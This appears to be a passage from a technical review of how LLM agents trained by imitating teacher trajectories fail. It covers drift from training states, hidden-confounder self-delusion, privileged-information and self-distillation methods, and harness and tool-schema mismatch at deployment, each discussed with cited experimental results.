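$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_T)^{1/2}\big)$$

In one dimension, this is $(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2 + (\sigma_S-\sigma_T)^2$. The distance grows if the two models' typical histories differ or if one model's histories vary more than the other's.

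The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. As a baseline, Lauffer and colleagues measured the distance between random subsets of the teacher's own rollouts. It stayed very low, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the gap.

The baseline rules out little else. Another strong model that solves the same bugs differently might be just as far from Claude, but the measurement included no such model. It also left out the students before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much imitation narrowed the gap. An early difference stays in the history, so it can affect later measurements even if the agent gets back on track. Late turns include only the rollouts that are still running, which are probably the harder ones. The sample of ten tasks is also small, and ten points give a poor estimate of a cloud's shape in 4,096 dimensions.

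A history can also be far from the training data without being bad, because the Fréchet distance also counts harmless differences, such as wording. Embeddings can carry information about success. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) used them to train a simple classifier for each task to tell successful rollouts from failed ones. Given one of each, the best classifiers ranked them correctly about 95 percent of the time. Unlike the Fréchet distance, though, these classifiers had learned from labelled examples which differences matter.

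### Disagreement with the teacher on the student's own runs

Li and colleagues measured drift as the reverse KL between student and teacher, averaged over tokens, using one rollout from a 4-billion-parameter student on each of 100 programming tasks. SFT first lowered it from about 0.27 to 0.10, but with further training it rose to 0.126. If these values use natural logarithms, the student at first gave its own tokens about 31 percent more probability than the teacher did, in geometric average, and this excess fell to 11 percent before rising to 13 percent. Students that also trained on teacher labels for states they reached themselves kept a reverse KL near 0.10.

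Li and colleagues attribute the rebound to covariate shift. Overfitting to the recorded trajectories could produce the same curve, and distinguishing the two explanations would require the same measurement on held-out teacher states.

The rebound also did little visible harm. On a fixed set of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the SFT student fell from a peak of 20 solved to 19 as the divergence rose by a quarter. A one-task drop could easily be noise.

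### Better prediction without better performance

Developers often monitor SFT by its loss on held-out teacher trajectories. Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024) that this can be misleading. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on successful trajectories from two much larger models doing office tasks in a web browser, such as filling in forms. They tried several learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. On new instances of the training tasks, the agent that was worst at predicting the teachers' steps performed best. On kinds of task missing from the training data, the agents all ended with similar predictions, but one largely lost its ability to do the tasks.

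Caccia and colleagues suggested two causes: covariate shift, which they call off-policy bias, and forgetting reasoning skills learned in pretraining. Their transcripts point to forgetting, at least for the agent they examined most closely. It performed best after 5,120 training samples. By 10,240 it had stopped writing out its reasoning, and it began every attempt at one task with `click(a324)`, an action that appears in the prompt only as a formatting example. Covariate shift can't explain this error because it happened on the first step, before the agent's own actions could have led it into unfamiliar states.

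Task success can also keep improving after validation loss starts to rise, as *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) often found in simulated household and science tasks. One plausible reason is that log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes on single tokens, while success depends on which steps the agent takes.

A similar pattern appears in robotics. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), more demonstrations lowered the error on held-out actions and raised success for every model. But among five model variants trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to do worse on the real robot arm. This inverse relationship is partly an artefact, because the models' errors were measured over different numbers of future steps.

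The loss is still a popular proxy for performance. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to compare training sets for coding agents. It tests this measure on four checkpoints, using only the first action of each task, before any drift can occur.

### Loops, repeated reading and missing submissions

A transcript in the appendix of Lauffer and colleagues' paper shows a 32-billion-parameter student getting stuck while trying to fix a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. The program was mishandling lists of files to ignore. The student opened the file that contained the bug with its fourth command. It then read two other files, mostly in chunks of 50 lines, returned to the first, and repeated the cycle. After 29 turns it had edited nothing, and Claude took over. Claude read the last two chunks, identified the cause and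 fixed it. The student's state was easy to recover from because the code was unchanged and the relevant lines were already in the history.

Loops like this don't always end in failure. Lauffer and colleagues searched trajectories that a student had started and a stronger model had finished, keeping only those that passed every unit test. They looked for the same action three times in a row, or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. They found one or the other in 8.5 percent of the trajectories in their 7-billion-parameter experiments and in 3.6 percent in the larger setting. (In the smaller setting the finishing model was itself prone to loops, so some of them may not be the student's.)

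They also had GPT-5 sort the failed runs of the 32-billion-parameter student by cause. About 21 percent ended without a submitted patch, and 58 percent of those, or about one failed run in eight, were stuck in a loop. After the student was trained on 3,000 more teacher trajectories, that share fell to about one failed run in eleven. In most failed runs, the agent submitted a patch that didn't work.

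In Li and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model submitted a patch in 52 percent of runs before SFT and in 98 percent after. Among the submitted patches that failed, the share with syntax or runtime errors rose from 7 to 20 percent. The model submitted far fewer patches before training, so the two sets of failed patches may not be comparable.

Li and colleagues also report that, of the remaining runs without a submission, 31 percent ended in loops after SFT and 44 percent after on-policy distillation. These figures deserve little weight because only about 11 of the 466 SFT runs ended without a submission, and one of the reported shares, 0.5 percent, is too small to come from 11 runs.

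Web agents fail in more varied ways. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same task at the point where they diverged. For most agents, the most common first wrong step was opening the wrong item's page. Some runs continued past the point where a successful run would have finished. Because the comparison is with successful runs, it shows where runs go wrong but not whether the agent had left its training data.

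### What happens after an inserted mistake

Researchers can measure the effect of a mistake by inserting one and comparing the run with an unaltered run of the same task. Gurram (2026) did this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the agent wrote its first tool call, the test software replaced one argument with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent then saw the result, so it could notice the mistake and repeat the call.

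Over 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, inserting an altered tool call raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. The increase was 44.7 points where the altered call ran without an error message, but that subset was selected by what happened after the change, so the comparison may be biased. Two models showed no effect because they rarely made a valid tool call. All seven were general-purpose models, and the harness didn't give them the tools' parameter names, which partly explains the high error rate without any insertion. The experiment shows that one early mistake often persists to the end of a task, but it doesn't test whether training on clean recordings makes recovery worse.

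*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trained agents to analyse satellite and aerial images, comes closer to addressing that question. It concludes that training on error-free expert trajectories made its agents choose the right tools more often but did not make them better at recovering from mistakes.

Going back a step can fail too. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), computer-use agents sometimes continued from an incorrectly restored screen as if it were correct. In one example, a terminal window covered the font menu, and the agent acted as though the menu were still open.

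*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) isolated the effect of having mistakes in the history. Models looked up numbers in a table and kept a running total over many turns. The experimenters made a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong and scored each new step relative to the total before it, so an inherited wrong total did not count as a new mistake. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling wrong totals. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by the wrong totals.

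Sinha and colleagues think the models tend to continue the pattern in their context, including any mistakes. None of these models had been fine-tuned on agent trajectories for the task, so a student may get some of its tendency to compound errors from its base model.

### Whether the drifted states are to blame

An agent that has drifted from its training data may fail because the task can no longer be completed, or because the agent handles a recoverable situation badly. *Failure as a Process* (2026) points out that an error is usually called unrecoverable only because nobody saw the agent recover from it. Letting a stronger model take over from that point is a better test of whether recovery was possible.

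Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, ran this test with an untrained 4-billion-parameter student and a 9-billion-parameter teacher. From the fifth turn onwards, they selected the turns where the student's reasoning diverged most from the teacher's predictions. The teacher then took over at each selected turn in eight separate runs. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Environment | Student continues | Teacher takes over | Teacher does the whole task |
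|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 39.9 | 44.2 | 63.1 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 6.1 | 10.2 | 33.5 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 18.6 | 27.5 | 32.0 |

Zhao and Yu conclude that the student had not drifted beyond what the teacher could handle, which holds for many of the states. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the teacher succeeded in at least one of eight takeovers for about half of the states from which the student had failed, but in WebShop it did so for only 14 percent. The takeovers also succeeded less often than the teacher did on whole tasks. The size of that gap is uncertain because the whole-task results in the last column come from different tasks, and the selected states may belong to harder tasks and have fewer turns left.

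Reasoning problems without tools allow a cleaner comparison. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), a teacher solved 57.8 percent of problems from the start and 53.7 percent when it had to continue a student's partial solution. The student's work made the problems somewhat harder, but a capable model could usually recover. Starting from a good state can also help a weak agent. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025), a student solved some shopping tasks it had previously failed once it started from certain states in an expert's runs, even though the expert had failed those tasks too.

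*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) trained one student on four versions of the same tasks to test whether the mismatch between training and deployment states itself lowers performance. The same teacher wrote every step that the student learned from, and the versions differed only in who wrote the history before that step. The student solved 33.3 percent of test tasks when it had written the histories itself and 29.2 percent when the teacher had. With histories from two larger models in the student's family, it solved 31.5 and 31.8 percent, but those results varied by four or five points between runs. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a difference in the same direction for agents that write tests for computer chips, with equal amounts of data and simulator use.

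These comparisons are the best evidence that the mismatch lowers performance, although a four-point gap over three runs is modest. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from matching the student's own states. A weaker model's history probably contains more mistakes than the teacher's, and practice at repairing mistakes may help whichever model made them.

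## When the demonstrator knew something the agent cannot see

A student can learn its teacher's recordings perfectly and still go wrong if the teacher chose its steps using a fact that the recordings leave out. Each recorded step then carries information about that fact, and a model trained to predict the recordings learns to use it. The student's own steps carry no such information, but the student still treats them as evidence about the fact. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. The missing fact is a hidden confounder, an unseen cause that affects both the teacher's step and what happens next.

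### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Let $\Theta$ be the box with the prize, $A$ the box that the player opens and $O$ what the player finds. The training data include $A$ and $O$ but not $\Theta$.

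A model trained on these recordings can't tell which box the expert will open, so it gives each a probability of one half. Once it sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid \Theta=1)\,P(\Theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta} P(A=1 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty. It is right, because the expert never opens the other box.

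When the model plays, it picks a box at random, which is the best any player can do without knowing $\Theta$. If it opens box 1, its history looks the same as if the expert had opened box 1, so the same calculation again gives a prize probability of 1, although the real probability is one half.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written $do(A=1)$. The do-operator asks what follows if something outside the usual process sets $A$ and the rest of the world stays as it was. A doctor's prescription is evidence that the patient is ill, but a prescription that someone fills in at random is not. In the same way, the prize's location determined which box the expert opened, but it has no influence on the model's random pick. The calculation therefore drops the term for how the expert would choose, which leaves the original odds:

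$$P(\Theta=1 \mid do(A=1)) = P(\Theta=1) = \tfrac12$$

$$P(O=\text{prize} \mid do(A=1)) = \sum_\theta P(O=\text{prize} \mid \theta, A=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

This depends on knowing what causes what. If an assistant always put the prize in whichever box the player chose, a player who picked box 1 at random would be certain to find the prize there.

Compounding error is not the cause here, because the model has made no mistake in predicting the expert, and the history "box 1 opened" is as common in the recordings as in the model's own games. Covariate shift begins only when the model finds a frog, because no recording contains one.

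The guarantee that Foster, Block and Misra proved for behaviour cloning doesn't cover this case either. Their proof assumes that the environment responds to a given visible history in the same way whichever policy produced it. That assumption fails here because box 1 holds the prize every time the expert opens it, but only half the time when the student does.

### Why feedback may not correct the mistake

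Over several rounds, the player could learn from the results. Ortega and colleagues tested this with a game of five slot-machine arms. One arm pays out 75 percent of the time, and each of the others pays out 25 percent of the time. The expert knows the best arm and picks it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The table shows how one pull changes the odds that the chosen arm, rather than a given other arm, is the best.

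| How the model treats its own choice | After a payout | After no payout |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence | Multiplied by 18 | Multiplied by 2 |
| As an intervention | Multiplied by 3 | Divided by 3 |

The expert is six times more likely to pick an arm if it is the best one. A model that treats its own choices as evidence therefore multiplies the odds that an arm is best by six each time it pulls that arm, while a failure only divides them by three. After ten failures in a row on the same arm, it would assign a 99.6 percent probability to that arm being the best.

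In one sample run, the model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though the game paid out only five times and arm 1 was the best. In another, it happened to settle on arm 1. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing arm 1 by the end of all three sample runs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar game for 2,000 steps. They call the repetition latching, and note that engineers had seen it in the steering, braking and acceleration of learned driving systems. Latching depended sharply on the settings, and a small change in the noise could take cloning from matching the expert to guessing at random. Cloning also worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. The arithmetic above suggests this is because a less reliable expert's choices carry less information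 about the best arm.

### A refund agent that never saw the account status

Suppose the refund agent's teacher was a human clerk with a second screen that showed whether each account qualified for a refund. Half of them did. The clerk approved those and declined the rest, so every approval in the recordings is for an eligible account. But the software logged only the conversation and the tool calls.

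The student can't see the second screen, so it approves about half of the requests that look alike, and half of its approvals go to customers who don't qualify. After an approval, it writes "your account is eligible, so I have refunded your order", because that is what the clerk wrote after approving a request. If the customer then asks for free return shipping, which only eligible accounts get, the student may grant that too.

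The wrong payment and the false certainty have different causes. The student paid because it lacked information, and no training method can make it guess better than chance. But it could learn not to treat its own approval as evidence, and to check before granting anything else.

Language models without tools may do something similar. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to guess who wrote a research paper and outputs "Maxwell". The people who wrote its training text usually knew who the author was when they named one, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeats the claim in later sentences.

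### What removes the problem

The problem disappears if the history reveals the hidden fact. Suppose `find_order` returned the account status along with the order. The student's approval would then add no information about eligibility, so treating the approval as evidence or as an intervention would give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when observations are informative enough. Many agent tasks may be like this. A coding agent, for example, can usually read the same files as its teacher.

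Looking the fact up also works, but the student has to learn to do it. A clerk who can already see the account status has no reason to call an `account_status` tool, so the recordings would contain no such calls and SFT would teach the student not to make any. The simplest precaution is to give teachers only the tools and information the student will have.

More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they only confirm that the expert's box always holds the prize, which was already true of the expert. Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and results. A larger model doesn't help either, because the smaller one already predicts the data correctly.

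Douglas and colleagues tested retraining a model on its own attempts, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five changed at random. The recorded experts always knew the full code. A small transformer trained on their games expected the lock to open after it had set the last five switches, although it couldn't know their correct settings. Retraining it on its own games, with failed attempts marked as failures, reduced the KL divergence between its predictions and the true outcomes from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, as one would expect if retraining made the model less overconfident without revealing the code.

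The failure labels matter because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, retraining a model on its own text as though an expert had written it only confirms the model's delusions.

### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that needs an expert who can answer questions during training:

1. The trainer draws a hidden fact, such as the prize's location, and shows it to the expert but not to the student.
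2. The student gives each possible action a probability and samples one. That action goes into the history.
3. The expert names the action it would have taken at that point. The loss is $-\log$ of the probability that the student gave to the expert's action.
4. The environment responds to the student's action, and the next step begins.

They call this counterfactual teaching because the expert's action never takes place. The student chose its earlier actions without knowing the hidden fact, so in this data those actions carry no information about it beyond what the results reveal. With enough training, the student's policy approaches

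$$P(a_t \mid do(a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}),\, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

in which past results count as evidence and past actions do not. With the boxes, the student would sometimes find a frog, and the expert would then tell it to open the other box.

Recordings can't replace the expert. If the student opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording that starts with box 2 doesn't work as a substitute, because in that game the prize was in box 2.

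The procedure closely resembles DAgger, in which the teacher also supplies steps for the student's own states. But Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger matters less as the student gets better at predicting its teacher, while a hidden confounder biases even a perfect predictor.

### When interaction helps

Swamy and colleagues proved that training on the student's own states can close the gap to an informed expert if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. Over a long run, the student's average shortfall is then at most $H\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is its remaining error late in the run and $H$ is the largest total shortfall that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound for cloning instead adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones, when the student knows least. Swamy and colleagues also constructed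 problems in which cloning does as badly as this bound allows.

Experiments used simulated running robots with a target speed that only the expert could see. Cloned agents did worse on average when they saw the last five steps instead of only the current state, even though the extra history contained clues to the target speed. Agents trained with DAgger did not do worse with the extra history.

The conditions also imply that interaction won't help when the student makes only a single choice between two boxes, because it has no later step in which to use what it learns. Nor will it help when a mistake can't be undone, as may be the case with a refund to the wrong customer.

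A teacher who already knows the hidden fact is also bad at teaching a student to gather information. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof that interactive imitation of such a teacher leads to the QMDP approximation, a policy that values each action as if the hidden fact will become known right afterwards. It therefore never gives up reward just to gather information. If the clerk corrected the refund student live while still able to see the second screen, the clerk would tell it to "approve" or "decline", but never to "check the status first".

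### Teachers with privileged information

Some developers deliberately give the teacher privileged information, which is available during training but not at deployment, because it improves the teacher's corrections. In *Better than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) used it to train agents for household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. They first trained the student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, by behaviour cloning, then had it attempt tasks by itself. GPT-4o, which was given the location of every object, rewrote the reasoning and actions in the student's failed attempts, and the student trained on the corrections.

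The student's success rate rose from 65.7 to 91.8 percent over three rounds. Its teacher, GPT-4o, scored only 65.7 percent without the extra information. The student did equally well after two rounds when the teacher was instead a copy of itself that had this information.

The teacher was told to use the hidden information without revealing it. If a phone was on desk 1, the teacher might write that phones are often on desks, so desks are worth searching before drawers. The student can use that advice in a new house. ALFWorld also meets both of Swamy and colleagues' conditions, since searching reveals where things are and opening the wrong drawer wastes only a step.

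Choudhury and Sodhi then let the teacher use its hidden information to five different degrees, with one round of training at each. The student's success rate was 73.1 percent when the teacher barely used the information and 91 percent at the middle level. When the teacher openly cited object locations in its reasoning, the rate fell to 5.2 percent, far below where the student had started.

Their bound on the student's performance explains the trade-off:

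$$\text{student's average reward} \;\ge\; \text{teacher's average reward} - H\,(\epsilon_{\text{real}} + \gamma)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how far the teacher's behaviour is from anything a student without the hidden information could do, and $\gamma$ is the error that remains after training. Giving the teacher more information raises its reward but can also raise $\epsilon_{\text{real}}$.

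Self-delusion would explain the collapse at the highest level. A student that has learned to write "the kettle is on stove burner 2" without looking will make up a location and then act on it. But the experiment didn't test whether the student's later steps relied on its invented locations.

### Reasoning written with the answer in view

A similar problem can arise when someone fills in or rewrites a teacher's reasoning after the task is over. The writer already knows how the task turned out, and so may leave out the doubts and checks that a student would need.

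*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems without tools. On a sample of difficult problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 13,000 tokens per answer and 183 expressions of uncertainty such as "wait" or "maybe". When its prompt included a full solution, it averaged 1,900 tokens and 9 such expressions.

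They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 unaided answers or 800 guided ones. Although every answer had been checked for correctness, the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 54.8 to 51.0 percent with the unaided answers and to 20.2 percent with the guided ones.

The guided answers were also much shorter, so the loss of expressions of doubt may not be the whole cause. When Kim and colleagues penalised such expressions during reinforcement learning, performance also fell, though by less. But the penalty shortened the answers too, so this result doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

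### Teachers whose reasoning is hidden

Many of the strongest commercial models return their actions but hide most of their reasoning. The student usually sees the same history as the teacher, so in principle it could work out the missing reasoning itself. A student too weak to do so is in much the same position as one that cannot see information the teacher used. For example, if the teacher compared two dates in its hidden reasoning before approving a refund, the student may learn to approve refunds without comparing the dates.

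In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing reasoning lowers a student model's performance. They collected trajectories from DeepSeek V3.1, whose reasoning is visible, and trained students with and without that reasoning. The table gives success rates in percent on the retail part of τ-Bench, where agents help simulated shoppers.

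| Student | SFT with reasoning | SFT without | SFT with reasoning, then reinforcement learning | SFT without, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.2 | 0.7 | 16.3 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.4 | 15.2 | 23.3 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.8 | 29.1 | 23.5 |

The Llama student, which solved nothing before training, learned almost nothing from actions alone. For the Qwen students, which could already reason fairly well, training on the reasoning as well made no consistent difference at first, but it added about six points once reinforcement learning followed. Some of these results varied by three or four points between runs.

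### Self-distillation with hints

Penaloza and colleagues also used the demonstrator's actions as hints instead of training the model to copy them. In self-distillation, the same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes a hint, such as a list of the tool calls that solved the task. The student acts, and training penalises it for steps to which the teacher assigns low probability. Combined with reinforcement learning, this raised Qwen3-8B from 23.9 to 27.3 percent on the retail tasks and from 27.5 to 37.5 percent on a travel-planning benchmark. A variant in which the teacher produces the trajectories scored higher. Training teacher and student together gave 30.6 percent on the retail tasks and 41.1 percent on travel planning. Training only the student gave the best retail result, 31.1 percent. Training only the teacher, which shares its weights with the student,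 gave the best travel result, 44.1 percent.

Richer hints usually helped the basic method, but not always. On the retail tasks, the full list of calls and arguments made the hinted copy of Qwen3-8B more successful, but the student trained with it did worse. Penaloza and colleagues attribute this to the large gap the hint created between the two copies' probabilities.

In *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with multi-turn agents. Their hints were written skills, such as advice on how to break a task into parts. Self-distillation alone reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on search questions from 33.9 to 6.2 percent. Adding it to reinforcement learning had mixed results on ALFWorld, as the success rates below show.

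| Student | Reinforcement learning | With self-distillation | With gated self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1 | 32.0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2 | 80.4 | 85.9 |

The gated version gives most weight to tokens to which the hinted copy assigns a higher probability than the student does. A token that the hint makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as likely gets 0.03. Lu and colleagues reason that a lower probability may only mean the skill was irrelevant or the copy misapplied it. Their hints were general advice, so the failures probably came more from poor hints and drift over many turns than from hidden facts.

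Task variety also affects the outcome. Kim and colleagues found that models trained by self-distillation learned quickly on up to 128 mathematics problems, but with 512 they fell behind models trained by reinforcement learning. Self-distillation also made models worse at competition problems outside the training set. They think low variety explains earlier successes on chemistry questions, which came from only six types of problem. A model needs its checks for new problems but can drop them for familiar ones, so an agent with a narrow job may lose little from hints that would harm a general one.

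A hint doesn't reliably make the teacher a better judge either. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) started from points where a model had made an error and let copies of the model, with and without the solution, choose how to continue. Seeing the solution raised success from 57.4 to 63.1 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model but made no clear difference for an 8-billion-parameter model. Showing the solution to a separate, stronger teacher can even be a disadvantage. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student improved whether or not its 4-billion-parameter teacher had seen the solution, but it scored consistently lower when the teacher had.

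*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes several ways to limit the damage. One method runs another copy of the teacher that is given the answer but not the problem, and subtracts its influence, since that copy's predictions can't be based on the problem. Another gives the teacher criteria for a good answer instead of the answer itself, which allows different lines of reasoning. A third ignores the teacher's predictions at tokens where they differ too much from the student's, on the assumption that the hint caused the difference.

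## When tools, prompts or formats differ at deployment

An agent may choose the right step and still fail because the software around it has changed. Suppose the shop renames the refund agent's `find_order` tool to `search_orders`. The agent still calls `find_order` with the correct email address and gets an error. This is an interface mismatch, where the agent would choose well in its training setting but the interface differs at deployment. The difference may be in the system prompt, the tool names, the argument schema (which arguments each tool accepts), the tools' behaviour or the harness (the software that formats the model's context, parses its calls and returns the results).

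### Telling it apart from covariate shift

Interface mismatch can make even the first state of a task unfamiliar, because that state contains the new prompt and tool list. Covariate shift comes from the student's own steps, so the task still begins in a familiar state. Training on the student's own rollouts can correct covariate shift, but interface mismatch needs different data, because rollouts from the old harness contain no examples of the new one.

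*CoTrace* (2026) tests this. It alternates between automatically improving a harness and training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on terminal tasks in that harness. The SFT version learned from the model's own successful runs. The table shows the percentage of 300 SWE-bench Lite bug reports that each version solved.

| Model | In mini-swe-agent, an unfamiliar harness | In the harness developed with it |
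|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.7 | 37.3 |
| SFT on its own successful runs | 24.7 | 35.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 41.0 |

In the unfamiliar harness, the SFT model scored 10 points below the untrained model and ended 155 of the 300 tasks without submitting a patch. In the harness it was trained in, it scored 2.3 points below and submitted no patch on 64 tasks. Most of the drop therefore came from the change of interface, even though the model had generated its own training data.

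### Moving an agent to another harness

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four fine-tuned coding models and their base models in four harnesses. One of the fine-tuned models was SERA, the inexpensive agent that Shen and colleagues trained. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores were published previously.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
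|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, because each fine-tuned model's scores span more points than its base model's. But the fine-tuned models also have higher scores to begin with, so they can lose more points. In mini-swe-agent, the base Qwen3-32B keeps only 28 percent of its OpenHands score, while SWE-Lego keeps 71 percent. The fine-tuned models also beat their base models everywhere except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where the parser could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action.

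Other losses are harder to explain by format alone. Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models learn a harness's planning conventions, such as how finely to divide the work and when to move from exploring to editing. After they fine-tuned another model on 576 successful Claude Code trajectories, it gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 (eight tasks out of 500) in OpenCode. They interpret this as a planning skill that transfers, but most of the gain did not carry over to the other harnesses.

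Reinforcement learning seems to make a model less dependent on one harness than SFT does. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model in an unfamiliar harness. The valid-submission rate was 17.7 percent for the SFT version and 83.9 percent for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

### Converting old recordings

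Developers can rewrite old recordings in the new harness's format. Song and colleagues built a common format for agent data, and converting from it took about 150 lines of code for OpenHands and about 50 for SWE-agent. Training on the converted data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 2.8 to 20.4 percent in OpenHands and from 0.4 to 20.2 percent in SWE-agent.

Converted data are clearly useful, but Song and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison with trajectories recorded in the target harness. They list a score of 10.6 percent for the same model in OpenHands after training on SWE-Gym, a dataset recorded in that harness, compared with 20.4 percent after training on the converted collection. But SWE-Gym has only about 500 trajectories, and the converted collection includes them and is much larger, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of conversion.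 Conversion changes how each step is written, but not which step the teacher chose. If the original harness showed files 50 lines at a time, the converted trajectory will still page through them, even if the new harness can show a whole file at once.

*CoTrace* compared training on trajectories from the deployment harness with training on trajectories from many harnesses, without converting either set. Its search for a better harness produced successful trajectories in many candidate harnesses. One recipe trained on all of these, 149 to 308 per round, and none of its three model updates improved the score on 102 held-out tasks. The other used 30 to 50 trajectories per round, all from the harness chosen for deployment, and two of its five updates improved the score, adding six solved tasks in total. The recipes also differed in how fresh the data were and how many trajectories they allowed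 per task, so matching the harness may not explain the whole difference.

### Renamed and merged tools

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, changed only the tool schema. They wrote up to 32 versions of the same set of tools, used software to check that each version could carry out the same actions, and gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks. Success ranged from zero to 97 percent depending on the schema. Removing descriptions or reordering arguments made little difference to most models. Merging all the tools in a domain into one, with the operation as an argument, lowered success by a median of 19 points.

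They also did a second run to distinguish wrong actions from wrongly worded calls. In this run, the software executed any call that broke the schema but still corresponded to a valid action. This recovered the most successes with merged tools, where several models had chosen the right action but kept calling the individual tools by name.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested what happens when the tool schema changes after training. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on ALFWorld household tasks with calls such as `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. A mild change renamed the tool and its argument, so this call became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. A stronger change merged 13 tools into five, so the same step became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`.

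A 7-billion-parameter model adapted to the new names after training with one-line tool descriptions. But with the merged tools it solved only 2.7 percent of tasks, down from 13.5 percent before any training. When trained with a different algorithm, the same model made invalid calls 81 percent of the time. One was `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which belongs to neither schema.

A third version was trained with fuller descriptions, a list of currently usable tools and a note of what the agent was carrying. With merged tools, 95.7 percent of its calls were valid, and its success rate fell from 86.9 to 69.6 percent. A model trained with the list but only short descriptions still made invalid calls 75 percent of the time, so the list alone was not enough. Training with fuller descriptions may have taught the model to use them.

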